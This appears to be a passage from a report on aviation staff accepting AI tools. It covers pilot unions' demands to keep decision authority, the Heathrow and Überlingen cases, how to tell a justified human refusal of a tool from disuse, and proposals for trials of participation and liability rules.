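The pilot associations ECA and IFALPA mainly demand that pilots keep authority over decisions. They want an AI system to offer a pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and its level of confidence in them. The pilot should choose, start any action and be able to override automation that relies on the AI. If a pilot shared decisions with an AI system, the associations argue, nobody could be sure who was liable, and pilots might then choose whatever moved the liability elsewhere instead of the best action.

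Another concern is the use of flight data to train AI. Airlines record large amounts of this data, and pilots consent on the understanding that the airline will use it only for safety monitoring and investigation. ECA and IFALPA want developers to get pilots' collective consent before training AI on these records, and to compensate the pilots. They also want AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system, which they think rules out "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace.

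They object to regulators' efforts to create trust in AI, calling them "a branding exercise". They say trust should come from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and should be no greater than the system deserves. They therefore want training, but not as a way to win acceptance. Pilots should learn how each system works, where its limits are and how to challenge its output. Training should also strengthen critical thinking, decision-making under stress, and the creative and intuitive skills that automation might weaken. Where AI helps to grade trainees, instructors and trainees must be able to understand the grades, and developers must keep the models free of unfair bias.

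Much of this agrees with the research on calibrated trust, but some of the demands are weaker. Offering several options does not guarantee better decisions. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of diagnoses, for example, were misled more often than those who saw other formats. In an emergency, a pilot may have no time to compare options. A ban on systems that nobody can trace would also exclude many neural networks, however well they performed in tests. The demand for compensation may be fair, but it concerns who profits from the data rather than safety.

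### When resistance does harm

Rejecting a good tool also does harm. If the Heathrow controller's figures are right, the airport would have lost seven or eight landings in every hour of strong headwind without Time Based Separation, or more than 70 over a ten-hour day, and passengers would have faced delays and cancellations.

Preferring human instructions to a correct automated system can also kill people. In 2002 an onboard collision-avoidance system told the crew of a passenger jet over Überlingen in Germany to climb, while a controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose own system had also told its crew to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The crew followed a habit of preferring the human voice, and the rules of the time did not make it clear enough which instruction took priority.

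Professions also have interests to defend, and raising safety concerns can be a respectable way to defend them. NATS's senior managers told Pybus that skepticism is a normal reaction to change in the organisation, and he likens it to the opening position in a negotiation. The Heathrow controllers were confident that their job was too complex for a machine, although most of them knew little about what machines could do. That lack of knowledge is some reason to doubt their judgment of what machines will never be able to do.

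Controllers' organisations have not opposed automation as such. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, signed a joint statement supporting the modernisation and digitalisation of European airspace, according to SESAR JU, the EU's partnership for air traffic research. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) discusses the conditions under which controllers and machines should interact, and its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) describes a group that has drafted guidance on that interaction. A federation that only wanted to block the technology would have little reason to draft guidance on using it, though its support for modernisation in general does not commit any controller to a particular tool.

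### Telling justified refusal from disuse

Whether a refusal is justified or amounts to disuse depends on whether the tool would help under the terms staff are offered. In an invented example, a tool prevents four serious errors a year at a centre but fails completely about once in five years. If controllers who are out of practice would make 30 extra serious errors during that failure, compared with controllers in practice, the tool causes six errors a year on average and prevents four, so staff are right to refuse it. If the centre then schedules enough manual work to cut the 30 extra errors to 10, the tool causes two a year and still prevents four. Refusing it is then disuse, although neither the tool nor the staff's knowledge of it has changed.

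A controller who wants to protect their salary may still be right about the risks of an AI tool, so checking the objection is more useful than questioning the motive behind it.

| Objection | How to check it | When refusal looks like disuse |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is wrong too often in this sector | Replay the sector's recorded traffic with and without the tool | Controllers make fewer serious errors with it |
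| Controllers will lose their skills | Switch the tool off without notice in a simulator | Regular users cope as well as colleagues who work without it |
| Staff will take the blame | Read the written rules and past investigations | The centre has treated reasonable decisions fairly, whether staff followed or refused advice |
| Managers will misuse the records | Find out who can see individual results | Only people whom staff have agreed to can see them |

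Simulator training cannot resolve the objection that a tool will eliminate jobs. Staff are entitled to raise it, and management should negotiate about it openly, because otherwise staff may complain about the tool's accuracy instead.

EASA asked people who rejected a scenario what would change their minds, and it would be useful to ask controllers the same question about real tools. A controller who names a condition and accepts the tool once the centre meets it had a real objection, whereas one who keeps adding conditions may be resisting for another reason. However, people can also discover real problems as they learn more about a tool.

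### What participation, phased trials and clear liability have changed

There is less evidence that these measures work than their popularity suggests. Time Based Separation is the strongest example in favour of participation, but NATS involved controllers, obtained the regulator's approval, promised not to monitor performance and introduced a visibly useful tool that left decisions with controllers. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these mattered. Only some of the 14 controllers had worked on the project. One who hadn't mentioned working on it described himself as "quite indifferent" to new tools, since he would have to deal with them anyway. A compulsory tool can go into service without enthusiasm from controllers like him.

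A phased introduction helps only if the results of one phase can affect the next. SMART went from limited use around Washington to all 22 centres in about seven weeks, and lawmakers asked for a pause during the expansion. To learn whether phasing affected acceptance, the FAA would have needed to ask staff before and after, and to state in advance what result would stop the expansion.

The evidence that clear liability makes staff more willing to accept AI tools is mostly self-reported. Controllers and pilots say clear liability matters to them, and it seems to have reassured the Heathrow controllers. The accountability experiments described earlier measured errors, not willingness to accept a tool.

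A provider with several centres could test these measures when it next introduces a tool. It could introduce the tool at its centres in random order, giving half of them a written liability rule from the start and the other half the same rule six months later. Before and after each step, it would measure acceptance, how thoroughly controllers check the tool, and how often they follow wrong advice or reject good advice. The trial would have to compare whole centres, because watches within a centre talk to each other. Few providers have enough centres for a precise answer, so several would need to run the same trial.
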